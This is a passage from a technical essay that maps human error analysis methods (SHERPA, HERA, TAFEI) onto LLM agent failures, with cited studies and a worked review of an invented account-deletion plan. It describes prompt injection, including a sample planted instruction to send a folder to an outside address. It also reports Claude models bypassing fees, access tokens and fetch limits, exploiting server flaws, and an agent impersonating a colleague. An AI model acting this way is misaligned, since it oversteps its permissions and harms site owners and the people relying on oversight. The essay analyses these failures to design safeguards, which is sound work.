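| S2 Wrong selection | Chooses a synchronising tool, which will later delete the copy along with the originals | Unchanged |

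Eighteen of the modes apply to AI agents unchanged. A tool call specifies an operation and an object, and often a quantity, so most of the action errors apply directly. *ASPERA* (Coca, Gaynor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of A6 in which an office assistant sets up a meeting with the wrong people.

Three action modes describe movements of the hand and need a new meaning. The program decides how long its own work takes, so "too long or too short" has to refer to how long the agent waits or what time limit it sets. Direction becomes a matter of which folder is the source and which is the destination. Misalignment becomes a mismatch between the agent's data and the fields or format a program expects. (An agent that operates a screen with a mouse can also misalign in the original sense, by clicking beside a button.)

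SHERPA's checking and retrieval errors apply to AI agents without reinterpretation, and they matter a great deal. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites Mehtiyev and Assunção's analysis of 9,374 runs, in which gathering context and validating the work distinguished successful runs from failures. Communication errors can now occur between an agent and a person or between two agents.

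Among selection errors, making a wrong selection matters far more than omitting one, because an agent can't call a tool without naming it. In ASPERA, OpenAI's o1 model completed 73% of the tasks when its prompt described the functions of the office software, but only 28% when it first had to pick the functions it needed from a larger library. It picked about two-thirds of the required functions.

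A10 and C6 are possible but rarely help, because an analyst who has to imagine the wrong operation on the wrong object could write down almost anything.

### What agents got wrong in the tests

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) studied 148 traces, complete records of what an agent wrote and did. Some agents used OpenAI's o3-mini to answer questions by searching the web, and the others used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look for faults in software. Four annotators found 841 errors and sorted them into about 20 types, covering reasoning, planning and the software the agent depends on. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions made up 353 of the errors (42%).

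The 42% is partly a result of the test, because the researchers gave the software agent extra rules, such as limits on output length, to provoke errors. The annotators rated about 44% of the errors in this group as low impact, whereas failures in connections to other software were rare but hard to recover from.

Analysts could disagree about the SHERPA codes here too. One agent wrote that it would send a detailed task to a second agent, but its code only printed the task on the screen. The annotators called this a tool selection error, which would be S2. The second agent never received the message, so I1 fits at least as well.

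Malformed tool calls seem to be less of a problem in a more recent study. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, used 18 error types, ten for interaction with tools and websites and eight for the search or research itself. They classified all 19,574 steps that one model, MiroThinker-30B, took in about 400 web search tasks. There were interaction errors in 7,242 steps (37%):

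- In 4,627 (64% of the errors), the model used a tool for the wrong job, for example by typing a web address into a text search or looking for a scientific preprint on Wikipedia. This is S2.
- In 1,256 (17%), the page was missing, blocked automated visitors or had content the model couldn't read. SHERPA would leave these to the engineers who analyse the equipment.
- In 647 (9%), the model called a tool that didn't exist.
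- In only 120 (under 2%), the call was malformed or lacked a required part. This is A5 in its new meaning, or A9.

The number of such errors is a poor guide to whether the agent will succeed. MiroThinker answered 63% of one set of questions correctly, even though 72% of its steps contained an error. On another set, only 25% of its steps contained an error, but it answered just 17% of the questions correctly. The second set was presumably much harder, but the agent must also have recovered from most of its errors on the first.

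*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to plan review because it evaluated proposed actions before they were carried out. The study tested 12 models on 4,209 cases. In 1,109 of these, the model wrote a whole plan in advance. In another 900, it saw the results of earlier actions and chose the next one to three. A language model judged the answers and could record several errors in each. The table gives the percentage of answers with each error for two of the models.

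| Error | Nearest older mode | GPT-5, whole plan | GPT-5, next actions | GPT-4o, whole plan | GPT-4o, next actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misunderstood goal | HERA: wrong goal | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Task incomplete or ended early | A9, for the whole task | 2.9 | 0.8 | 33.5 | 2.7 |
| Broken constraint | HERA: rule violation | 16.4 | 5.9 | 43.7 | 7.4 |
| Faulty logic or order | P1; TRACEr: mis-ordered | 6.3 | 16.3 | 36.4 | 31.3 |
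| Misunderstood tool | A7 or S2 | 2.3 | 8.2 | 15.2 | 16.7 |
| Invented information | None | 3.8 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 2.1 |

GPT-5 did about equally well at both kinds of task (75% and 77% correct) but made different errors in each. Broken constraints were the most common error in whole plans for 11 of the 12 models, while faulty logic was the most common error for all 12 when they chose the next actions. Newer models have replaced most of these, so the error rates are probably too high by now. But the pattern held for both weak and strong models, which suggests that someone reviewing a plan written in advance should look first for broken constraints, an error SHERPA doesn't list.

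Teams of agents fail in further ways. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues derived 14 failure modes for such teams by studying traces. According to *AgentRx* (2026), a study of how to diagnose failed runs, their list covers team design, coordination and verification. SHERPA has families for coordination and verification but none for dividing work among agents.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has a longer list, with 26 specific labels for 3,211 failed runs. A random sample of 50 runs contained 81% of the labels on average, but reaching 99% took 2,000 runs. The common types appeared early, as they had at the London Underground ticket machines. One of the rarest labels was poor information sharing, which SHERPA's communication codes would prompt an analyst to consider before seeing any failures. A list like SHERPA's can therefore save an analyst from observing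 many runs, provided it covers the errors that occur.

### What SHERPA's list lacks

The failure studies include seven kinds of error that SHERPA covers only partly or not at all. Other techniques already have an error mode for five of them.

| Failure | SHERPA | Mode in another older list | New entry needed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misread goal | No code | HERA: wrong goal | No |
| Broken constraint | No code | HERA: rule violation | No, but it needs a wider definition |
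| Stopping early | A9, if applied to the whole task | Hollnagel: premature finish | No |
| Repeated action | No separate code | TRACEr: action repeated | No |
| Extra action | No separate code | TRACEr: extraneous act | No |
| Invented information | R1 or R2, in part | None | Yes |
| Instructions planted in retrieved text | No code | None | Yes |

HERA's separate lists of goal errors and plan errors are useful here. AgentRx makes a similar distinction between an agent that departs from a correct plan and one that understands what the user wants but forms the wrong plan. A reviewer can find a wrong plan by reading it, but a departure from a correct plan appears only when the agent acts.

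The analyst needs no new code for stopping early if they follow Embrey's advice and apply the list to the whole task as well as to each step. "Left unfinished" then covers an agent that answers after reading two of the ten documents it needs. The psychologist Erik Hollnagel's list of 1993, which Bolton reproduces, also contains "premature finish". Agents also make the opposite error of failing to stop, which matches HERA's failure to terminate the plan. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has separate categories for stopping too soon, failing to stop and repeating steps in a loop.

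A repeated tool call may only waste time, as when an agent copies a folder twice, but it can also lose money, as when an agent sends a payment twice. *WorldBench* (2026), a test of agents in several languages, has a category for extra actions called "collateral edit", which covers unwanted changes the agent makes during a task. Such edits made up a substantial share of the failures for every agent tested.

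The two plan codes in the chemical engineers' handbook are also worth keeping. Sun and colleagues gave models tasks that were impossible because a necessary tool was missing. GPT-5 declined 75% of these tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 16%. A model that attempts such a task has ignored a precondition of the plan, an error covered by code P1.

Invented information needs its own entry. If an agent has to look up how many years the company keeps its records but doesn't open the file, a SHERPA analyst would enter R1, "information not obtained", and might expect the agent to stop without a number. A language model may instead make up a plausible number, such as seven years, and delete everything older. R2, "wrong information obtained", is closer, but it implies that the agent read the wrong line or an outdated file, so a reviewer might look for a faulty source when the agent used none. The new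 entry could be "uses information that no source supplied", and the reviewer would check every value in the plan for this error.

People invent information too, but the machine they operate usually limits what they can do with it. A pilot can turn the wrong knob but not one that the cockpit doesn't have. An agent, however, can call a tool that doesn't exist, an error that *UniACE* (2026) groups with invalid parameters. Such calls usually fail. An invented number is more dangerous because the program will probably accept it.

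Prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material the agent reads, also needs a new entry. A web page or document may contain a sentence such as "send a copy of this folder to the following address", and the agent may obey it as if it came from the user. Deshpande and colleagues mention that language models have trouble telling instructions from data, but neither they nor the teams of Sun and Yu have a separate category for prompt injection, probably because nobody attacked the agents in their tests. How often this error occurs depends on attackers, so ordinary test runs can't show its frequency.

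In SHERPA, the analyst checks whether the information at a reading step could be missing, wrong or incomplete. But an agent may read the right page from beginning to end and still pick up an instruction from someone with no right to give it. What the agent does next could be coded as an "extraneous act", but that code wouldn't lead the analyst back to the reading step, where the trouble starts. A reviewer also needs to ask at every reading step whether the text could contain such instructions.

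### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) provides a test of these lists. It describes actions by the company's Claude models, some of them on websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic sorts the actions into four categories:

- exploiting a basic flaw in software to run commands on a server
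- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

In an example of the third category, the task step is "download the data" and the agent gets the right file by avoiding the fee. A SHERPA analyst would ask whether the agent might leave the step out, do only part of it or download the wrong file. The answer to all these questions is no, because the list describes ways of failing at a step and the agent has succeeded. The nearest code is I1, since the agent could have asked for permission, but it applies only if the HTA includes asking as a step.

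TAFEI would do no better, because it treats a transition as legal if it is possible and serves the user's goal, and avoiding the fee meets both tests. The analyst would have to add a third test for whether the user or the website's owner permits the change. *AgentAtlas* (2026) makes the related point that an agent scored by its results can reach the correct state by an unsafe path.

HERA's "rule violation" fits the third and fourth categories, and probably the first. The form is harder to classify without knowing the task. If Claude should have filled in a practice version of the form, submitting the real one was the right action on the wrong object (A6). If it shouldn't have submitted any form, the submission was an extraneous act.

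The usual definition of a violation is hard to apply to agents because it depends on intent. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) defines a violation as a deliberate deviation from a rule or procedure, and an error as something the person didn't intend. A reviewer can see from a trace that an agent used a link-shortening service, but it is much harder to establish whether the agent meant to break a rule. The reviewer can avoid this problem by defining the mode as "the action breaks a restriction that applied to it", which covers both an agent that overlooked the restriction and one that looked for a way around it.

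A rule-violation mode would be useful even when the plan looks harmless. A plan that includes "download the data" may not mention a fee, because the agent discovers it only when it reaches the page. A reviewer who considers rule violations at this step has to find out what restrictions apply and what the agent might do if the website blocks access.

Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the actions much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Like an interlock on a valve, this remedy works whatever the cause, but it wouldn't suit a customer whose agent needs the web.

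### Outward errors or their causes

Outward error modes seem to transfer to agents better than psychological error mechanisms do. A reviewer can see that an agent deleted the wrong folder. Mechanisms such as "topographic misorientation" describe a person who reaches for things. Even "memory failure" means something different for a language model, which may lose an instruction because the record of the task is longer than the model can process at once.

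TRAIL illustrates the problem because some of its labels include a supposed cause. Deshpande and colleagues define "resource abuse" as calling a tool too often because of memory issues. The annotators also classed one agent's breach of a 500-character limit as a failure to handle context, which implies that the agent had lost track of the rule, although the trace showed only that the agent had broken it. Reviewers checked the labels in 30 of the software traces and changed few of them, but a third of the changes involved resource abuse. This is weak evidence, since it amounts to about eight changes.

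The evidence that a list of outward errors helps a reviewer is better. Sun and colleagues had six models revise their plans after a critique. The share of correct whole plans rose by an average of 15 percentage points when the critique didn't use the list of six error types, and by 31 points when it did. The list made little difference when the models were choosing only their next actions, where the gains were four and five points. Part of the 31-point gain may come from the scoring, because the judge worked from the same list and the revised plans may just have suited its standards. In a separate test with three models, plans revised after such a critique did somewhat better than the original plans when agents carried them out.

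An outward description of an error can also be enough to prevent it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The program doesn't have to establish why the model made the attempt.

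HEIST partly fits AI agents. Its remedies, such as team training, are of little use for an agent, but its questions about working conditions still make sense. "Interface" can refer to the descriptions of the tools, "procedures" to the instructions in the prompt, and "complexity" to the number of tools on offer. Sun and colleagues found that adding up to ten irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones reduced GPT-5's share of fully correct plans from 77% to 55%. A HEIST analyst who asked whether similar tools could confuse the agent would have identified a real problem, whatever the mechanism.

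The main objection to relying on outward modes is that they list possible errors but not which ones a particular model is likely to make. Yu and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on the same web search tasks as MiroThinker-30B, with the same two tools. The table gives the number of tasks, out of about 400 per model, in which the judge found each kind of error.

| Error | MiroThinker-30B | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
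| Stopped before finding enough evidence | 18 | 174 |
| Ignored useful evidence it had found | 50 | 6 |
| Relied on search summaries without opening the pages | 34 | 38 |
| Kept following irrelevant leads | 26 | 5 |
| Wrote poor search queries | 79 | 67 |
| None | 198 | 113 |

A reviewer working through SHERPA's list would ask the same questions about both models. With these figures, the reviewer could start by asking whether GPT-5-mini will stop too soon and whether MiroThinker will use what it finds. SHERPA doesn't include the second question, because its retrieval codes are based on the assumption that people take into account the information they obtain.

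Agents that write research reports differed just as much. One system drifted from its goal in 51 of its 100 reports and made unsupported claims in 25, while the other drifted in 7 of its 100 and made unsupported claims in 80. The two systems used different software and different models, so either could explain the difference.

These counts depend on the judgement of another language model, GPT-5, which seems to have been too strict on one set of questions. It marked 81 of GPT-5-mini's 100 attempts as faulty, most of them for stopping early, although 41 of the 100 answers were correct. At least 22 correct answers therefore came from attempts marked as faulty. An attempt that stops early and happens to be right may still deserve the label, but these counts don't show how often the agent gives wrong answers.

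SHERPA's probability column could hold figures like these. A company can run an agent on 400 test tasks and count its errors before using it, whereas a chemical plant can't ask an operator to fill the same tanker 400 times. The counts apply only to the model, tools and instructions tested, so the company would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed one of them.

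## Consequence and recovery columns for AI-generated plans: a worked review

An error mode describes how a step could go wrong. A reviewer deciding whether to approve a plan also needs to know what would happen next and whether anyone could undo the damage. SHERPA records these in its consequence and recovery columns. A plan for deleting inactive customer accounts shows how well the columns work for an AI agent. The plan, its numbers and its ratings are invented.

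A company has to delete the accounts of customers who haven't logged in for two years. The exceptions are accounts under a legal hold, which the company must keep because of a lawsuit or an official inquiry. An agent proposes nine steps:

| Step | Kind of step | SHERPA modes to consider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Read the retention policy | Retrieval | 3 |
| 2 List the inactive accounts | Retrieval | 3 |
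| 3 Choose archiving or deletion | Selection | 2 |
| 4 Check for legal holds and take those accounts off the list | Check | 6 |
| 5 Back up the accounts on the list | Action | 10 |
| 6 Email the owners | Communication | 3 |
| 7 Delete the accounts | Action | 10 |
| 8 Check that the number deleted matches the list | Check | 6 |
| 9 Report to the administrator | Communication | 3 |
| Total | | 46 |

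The agent does steps 1 to 6 on the first day. It then gives the owners 14 days to log in and keep their accounts before it does steps 7 to 9. The company erases every backup 30 days after making it.

Classifying the steps first removes almost four-fifths of the 216 questions needed to try all 24 error modes on all nine steps. Checking for the errors that SHERPA covers poorly would add 40 questions. A reviewer could ask about broken constraints, repeated actions, extra actions and invented information at every step (36 questions), about planted instructions at the two retrieval steps (two questions), and about a misread goal and stopping early once each for the whole plan (two questions). The total would be 86 questions, still well under half of 216.

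### Seven rows of the worksheet

The correct list of inactive accounts has 1,200 entries. Three are under a hold because of tax inquiries, which the company records in a different register from lawsuits. For simplicity, suppose no owner logs in during the 14 days.

| Step and mode | What the agent does | Consequence | Recovery | Probability | Critical? | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
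| 1, R2 | Reads an old policy with a limit of one year | Deletes accounts a year too soon | Step 6 | Medium | Yes | Give the agent only the current policy |
| 2, R3 | Reads only the first 1,000 results | Keeps 200 accounts too long | Step 8 | High | No | Compare the list with the database's own total |
| 4, C2 | Checks the register of lawsuits but not the register of tax inquiries | Deletes three accounts under a hold | Step 8 | Medium | Yes | Make the deletion tool refuse accounts under a hold |
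| 4, C5 | Checks for holds on day 0, but a new one arrives on day 9 | Deletes an account under a hold | Step 8 | Low | Yes | Check again just before deleting |
| 5, A9 | Backs up the customers' details but not their orders | Nobody can fully reverse a mistaken deletion | None | Medium | Yes | Restore a few accounts as a test |
| 6, I2 | Sends the deletion notice to every customer | Alarms customers whose accounts are safe | None | Low | Yes | Have a person approve the recipients |
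| 7, A6 | Deletes the accounts on the first list, made before the hold check | Deletes three accounts under a hold | Step 8 | Low | Yes | Let the tool delete only the accounts on the approved list |

Step 8 works as the recovery step for only one of these errors, though it is the obvious choice for four of them because it is the only check after the deletion.

If the agent checks only the register of lawsuits, the three accounts stay on the list. The agent deletes 1,200 accounts, finds that this matches the 1,200 on the list, and reports that everything went as planned. Comparing the counts can't reveal the error because the list itself was wrong. It also misses the error when the agent reads only 1,000 results, since the agent then deletes 1,000 accounts from a list of 1,000, and when a new hold arrives after the hold check.

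The last row has the same consequence as the third but a different cause. The agent does the hold check properly and makes a final list of 1,197 accounts, but then uses the first list by mistake and deletes 1,200. An administrator who notices that the count is three too high can work out which accounts are missing, but needs the backup to restore them.

### Splitting the recovery column

The entry "Step 8" therefore combines several questions. A reviewer could replace the recovery column with four columns: how someone would notice the error, which step would reveal it, whether anyone could reverse the effect, and the deadline for doing so.

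| Error | How someone would notice | Which step would reveal it | Can anyone reverse the effect? | By when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old policy (1, R2) | An owner objects to the email | 6, if the owner reads it | Yes, from the backup | Day 30 |
| Incomplete list (2, R3) | The database's total is higher than the list | None | Yes, by running the task again | Any time |
| One register missed (4, C2) | Someone looks for an account and can't find it | None | Yes, from the backup | Day 30 |
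| New hold missed (4, C5) | Someone looks for an account and can't find it | None | Yes, from the backup | Day 30 |
| Incomplete backup (5, A9) | A test restore fails | None | Yes, with a new backup | Before step 7 |
| Wrong recipients (6, I2) | Customers reply | None | No | Before step 6 |
| First list used (7, A6) | The count is three too high | 8 | Yes, from the backup | Day 30 |

The recovery deadline matters most for the missed register. The agent deletes the accounts on day 14 and the company erases the backup on day 30, which leaves 16 days to restore them. If the company's lawyers open these files once every 60 days, on a schedule unrelated to the deletion, they have a 16 in 60 chance (about 27%) of discovering the loss in time. The company will therefore probably lose the records, even though the deletion is reversible in principle. It could keep the backup longer, or change step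 8 so that the agent compares the deleted accounts with both registers.

The new columns also show that four rows rely on the backup, and the row for step 5 is about the backup being incomplete. If that error happens too, the other four entries are wrong. A reviewer who sees the same safeguard in several rows should ask for it to be tested before step 7.

A backup cannot undo the email. The company can send a correction, but the customers have already read the first message, and some may have moved their business elsewhere. All the protection against this error has to come before step 6. Null and colleagues similarly write that, for spacecraft, a second check or a later inspection may not be feasible if an error takes effect immediately.

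Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agents' actions into four classes that fit the reversibility column:

- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, leave the outside world unchanged.
- Reversible actions have an exact undo, such as deleting a file the agent has just created.
- Compensable actions have no exact undo, but a further action can make the result acceptable. Their examples are sending a correction after an email and cancelling a ticket for a fee.
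- Irreversible actions have no acceptable remedy, or only one that costs too much. Deleting unique data without a backup is an example.

In the account plan, steps 1 to 4 and step 8 are idempotent, backing up is reversible, and the email and the report are compensable at best. Deletion is reversible only until day 30, and only if the agent has made a complete backup. A permanent label on the deletion tool would sometimes be wrong, so the reviewer has to classify the action at its place in the plan.

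### A TAFEI matrix for the same plan

TAFEI, which looks for changes of state that a system allows but that don't serve the goal, is useful for finding errors that software could block. The list of accounts can pass through five states:

Listed → Cleared → Backed up → Notified → Deleted

"Cleared" means the agent has done the hold check, and "Notified" means it has emailed the owners. Suppose the agent's tools accept any call at any time. The letters A to F mark illegal transitions. Blank cells are moves backwards or no move at all, which this small version leaves out.

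| From / to | Cleared | Backed up | Notified | Deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listed | L | A | B | C |
| Cleared | | L | D | E |
| Backed up | | | L | F |
| Notified | | | | L |

Three of the six errors end in "Deleted". In C the agent deletes accounts straight from the first list, in E it deletes them before making a backup, and in F it deletes them without telling the owners. One rule could block all three if the deletion tool refused to run without records of the hold check, a finished backup, and an email at least 14 days old. The backup and email systems should create these records themselves, because an agent that writes its own and wrongly records the backup as finished will unlock the deletion.

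The email tool needs a rule too, because in B the agent tells people that it will delete accounts the company has to keep. The other two errors matter less. Backing up before the hold check (A) is harmless if the check follows, and so is emailing before the backup (D) if the backup is ready before the deletion. A strict designer could still block both, but that would also stop some sensible plans.

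The matrix doesn't reveal the missed register, because an agent that checks only one of the two registers still moves the list from "Listed" to "Cleared", which is a legal transition. A stronger rule would make the deletion tool look up every account in both registers at the moment of deletion. That would prevent all three errors in the worksheet that lead to the deletion of an account under a hold, provided the registers are up to date.

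Such a rule works only if the agent has no other way to delete accounts. An agent with direct access to the database could bypass the tool, much as Anthropic's models used link-shortening services to get around limits on fetching web pages.

### How often agents repair their errors

In October 2026, Hu, Li and colleagues tested in *CUA-Recovery* whether agents notice and repair their own errors, as a reviewer might hope, when those errors have gone unrepaired for some time. Six agents carried out long tasks in a simulated personal workspace with up to 17 applications, using the mouse and keyboard and, in some cases, typed commands. The researchers collected 619 failed attempts, and annotators found the decisive error in each, such as opening the tax return for the wrong year.

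The researchers then restored the computer to the state it was in 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the error, and the agent that had made the error continued from there. This gave 2,250 starting points across 100 tasks. The agents could see the instructions and the recent history, but nobody told them that anything was wrong. An agent passed if it completed the whole task in at least one of three tries.

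GPT 5.5 had the best result, 25.5%, when it resumed 20 steps after the error. Kimi-K3 reached 23.1% at the same point. Claude Opus 4.8 never exceeded 7.7%, and none of the three open-source agents exceeded 6.4%. Half of the errors took at least 17 steps to become obvious, and most became obvious only at the very end of the attempt.

These figures don't show how often agents recover from errors in general, because the test left out errors that the agents had already undone. When it started afresh, GPT 5.5 completed 85% of the shorter tasks that the researchers used to build the test. Only 69 of the 2,250 starting points came from GPT 5.5, an average of fewer than 12 for each delay, so the differences in its results between delays mean little.

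Noticing an error didn't help much. Averaged over the six agents, single runs succeeded 15.6% of the time when the agent noticed the error and 12.2% when it didn't. Hu and colleagues also wrote a warning to give the agents when they resumed, but published results only for runs without it.

Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, compared agents with and without a warning. They took 129 errors that agents had made in simulated customer service and other software tasks, restored the state just after each error, and had up to 12 models continue from there. Each model tried each of its errors four times, with different amounts of help. A complete recovery meant fixing the error, damaging nothing else and finishing the task. In the customer service tasks, the agent also had to tell the user about the error.

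| Help given | GPT-6.1-sol: error fixed | GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery | All models: error fixed | All models: complete recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Told that an earlier action was a mistake | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Told which action it was | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Given a repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

GPT-6.1-sol was the best of the 12, though it faced only 75 of the errors. Some errors had no fix. Of the 37 it faced that were known to have one, it recovered completely from 54% with a repair plan.

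The warning alone made almost no difference, so "alert the agent" is a weak entry in the account plan's recovery column. The reviewer should instead write down where the backup is, which command restores an account, and how to confirm that the restore worked. A person or an ordinary program could then carry out the repair.

Deleted records were especially hard to repair. In one set of tasks, open-weight models restored a deleted record in 2 of 60 attempts, even though a fix existed and they had a repair plan. A passing test at the end of a task can also be as misleading as the count at step 8. In the same environment, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test had not fixed the original errors, which included duplicate payments.

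Dokme and colleagues also studied when repair becomes impossible. In nine of 30 recorded attempts, repair was possible just before the wrong action but impossible just after it. Another 14 were still repairable at the end, and the remaining seven were unclear. In one of the nine, a user wanted to add a company's stock to a watchlist, but the agent placed an order to buy a share. The system could cancel the order but not remove it from the records. Only prevention will help with errors like this, so the last column should read "before the action".

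Two other studies found that agents repair errors quite well once someone asks them to or they notice the error themselves. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), the coding agent Codex had written programs that later failed without raising an alarm when conditions changed. When asked to revise them without being told what had changed, Codex repaired 69 of 77 programs for the video game Seaquest and all 92 in two other kinds of task. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents working in stages failed to notice an earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. They repaired the error in 34 of the 50 cases where they did notice it.

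Part of the difference may be that most of the models in *SecondChance* were fairly small. The kind of task probably matters too. A programmer can edit a faulty program and run it again, often with nothing else to clean up. Steps 1 to 5 of the account plan are similar, and a good check before step 6 might be all they need. After that, an agent that notices an error also has to repair the company's records or its customers' trust.

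### Looking for an undo before acting

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for a way to undo each action before the agent carries it out. A person first lists which tools can reverse which others. The program scores each action's reversibility from 0 to 1, and a sequence of actions gets the score of its least reversible step. If the score is below 0.8, or the program finds no complete undo, it blocks the action.

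Six models did simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company, and the program improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. It raised the scores of four models on the airline tasks by 0.11 to 0.18, but on the shop's tasks it cut the score of one of the stronger models from 0.46 to 0.21. These scores measure whether the agent completed the task, not how much harm the program prevented.

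The account plan shows why such a rule can be too strict. Kang and colleagues give a score of zero to any action with an effect outside the system, including an email to a customer, so the program would block step 6 every time, although the owners need the notice. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a more flexible rule that requires explicit authorisation for actions nobody can compensate for. *Task-State Governance* (2026) adds an on-screen warning. When someone asks to roll back a task, it marks the effects that the system can't undo. The paper gives deleting account archives as one example of an irreversible action.

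Others attach an undo to each step in advance. Database designers have done this since the 1980s with "sagas", which divide a long transaction into small ones and give each a compensating operation. SagaLLM, a system from 2025, applies the idea to agents. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for using a language model to work out details of the compensating call, such as which records to restore, because the model may invent them. In the account plan, the deletion tool could avoid this by saving the number of every account it deletes.

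*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory and state, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to roll back changes. Even fewer included a way to undo effects outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion. A reviewer therefore shouldn't assume that an action can be undone unless someone has shown that the undo works.

### Which columns still work

The consequence column needs the least change. Deleting an account has the same effect on the company's records whether a clerk or an agent does it. The scale may differ, though, because a clerk who deletes accounts one by one may notice a problem after the first few, while an agent can delete 1,200 in one call. The column should therefore state the greatest harm a single call could do.

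Deleting a small batch first would limit that harm, but it may not reveal every error. If the agent picks 100 of the 1,200 accounts at random, the batch has only about a 23% chance of including any of the three under a hold. Even if it does, someone has to check the batch against the right register to notice. A trial batch is better at revealing errors that affect most of the accounts, such as an incomplete backup.

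Criticality also carries over, because it depends on what the company cares about. The split recovery column can make the rating more consistent. For example, the company could rate an error as critical if it does serious harm and nobody is likely to discover it before the deadline for reversing it.

The probability column is the weakest, because a new model has no history and the old model's record may be misleading. In the customer service tasks with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about its error in 74% of the runs without a repair plan, while no other model did so in more than 6%. Training can also change a single model's figures. Hu and colleagues trained one model on 8,577 examples of recovery, and the share of errors it recognised rose from 20% to 35%.

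Test runs won't settle the probability rating for rare errors. If an agent never makes a certain error in 400 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, a company that runs the task 1,000 times a year would see the error seven or eight times. The worksheet should record the model version and the number of test runs beside each rating. If an error is irreversible, it is better not to rely on a "low" rating alone.

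Remedies change the most. SHERPA analysts often recommend training, clearer labels or better equipment, but a company that rents a model usually can't retrain it, though the developer can. The remedies for the account plan mostly limit what the agent may do, add software checks, or change the plan's steps. For example, the deletion tool rejects accounts under a hold, a program compares two totals, and the agent checks for holds a second time.

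Null and colleagues offer a useful worksheet for organising these remedies, with separate columns for preventing an error, making it less likely, helping people detect and recover from it, and limiting its consequences. For the emails, a tool that sends messages only to approved addresses could prevent the error, and a cap on the number of messages would limit the consequences. The cap would still help if someone had approved the wrong list.

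They also distinguish physical or software barriers from measures that depend on people's compliance, such as procedures and warnings, which may protect less well. An instruction in the agent's prompt not to delete accounts under a hold is comparable to a warning, while a tool that refuses to delete them is a software barrier. But barriers can also create hazards. If the register of holds is offline and the tool refuses every deletion, the company may keep personal data longer than the law allows. The reviewer should add a row for that hazard too.

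### When the agent changes its plan

A serious objection to reviewing plans this way is that agents replan as they work. After an administrator approves the worksheet, the agent may follow a new plan that nobody has reviewed.

The new plan can be strange. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where a file was. It was logged in to the company's chat as an administrator, so it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A reviewer would be unlikely to predict this from a step that read "ask Alex Turner".

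The approval should apply to actions and their objects as well as to the written plan. In the account example, the administrator would approve 1,197 account numbers, and the deletion tool would accept no others. The agent could then change its plan without being able to delete anything else. It could also work in batches of 100 without a new review, since the accounts and the conditions for deleting them would stay the same.

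Other changes should stop the agent. Suppose the email service is down and the agent decides to delete the accounts now and write to the owners later. The plan still has all nine steps, but the deletion now comes before the notice, which is error F in the matrix. The rule in the deletion tool would block the deletion whether or not anyone had seen the new plan. An agent with this tool couldn't do much harm by renaming itself unless its permissions included renaming accounts, which this task doesn't require.

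The reviewer doesn't need to start again after every change. Zhai and colleagues studied a related problem, in which a user changes the request while the agent is working. Their program finds the earliest hard-to-reverse action that conflicts with the new request, returns to the point just before it, and keeps the work done up to then. In simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, this method produced results about as good as those from starting again, and wasted less than a tenth as many steps.

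A reviewer could likewise keep the rows before the first changed step, but has to recheck every row that mentions a changed step, because earlier rows may name later steps as their recovery. If the agent drops step 6, for example, the old retention policy in step 1 would go undetected, even though step 1 hasn't changed.

The assumptions behind the plan also need rechecking. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents rarely acted on it. They retried, replanned or otherwise responded in 34 runs, but never completely removed the fault. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the false belief that had caused the problem. The sample contained only failures, so it was unlikely to include successful repairs, and a language model did the annotation.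 Still, a reviewer who reads only the changed steps could easily miss an assumption that both plans rely on, such as that backups last for 60 days.

Under NASA's guidance, the team keeps updating an error analysis as the design develops. An agent may need such updates within minutes rather than months. If it asks for approval too often, people will probably start approving without reading, so it makes sense to require new reviews only for changes that affect compensable or irreversible actions.

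This approach suits the account plan because most of its steps are predictable, but it suits open-ended work less well. An agent looking for the cause of a server fault can't list its steps in advance, since each one depends on what it has just found. A reviewer could still go through the error modes for each tool the agent may use and decide which calls need a backup or a person's permission, but would have no later steps to enter in the worksheet as points of recovery.
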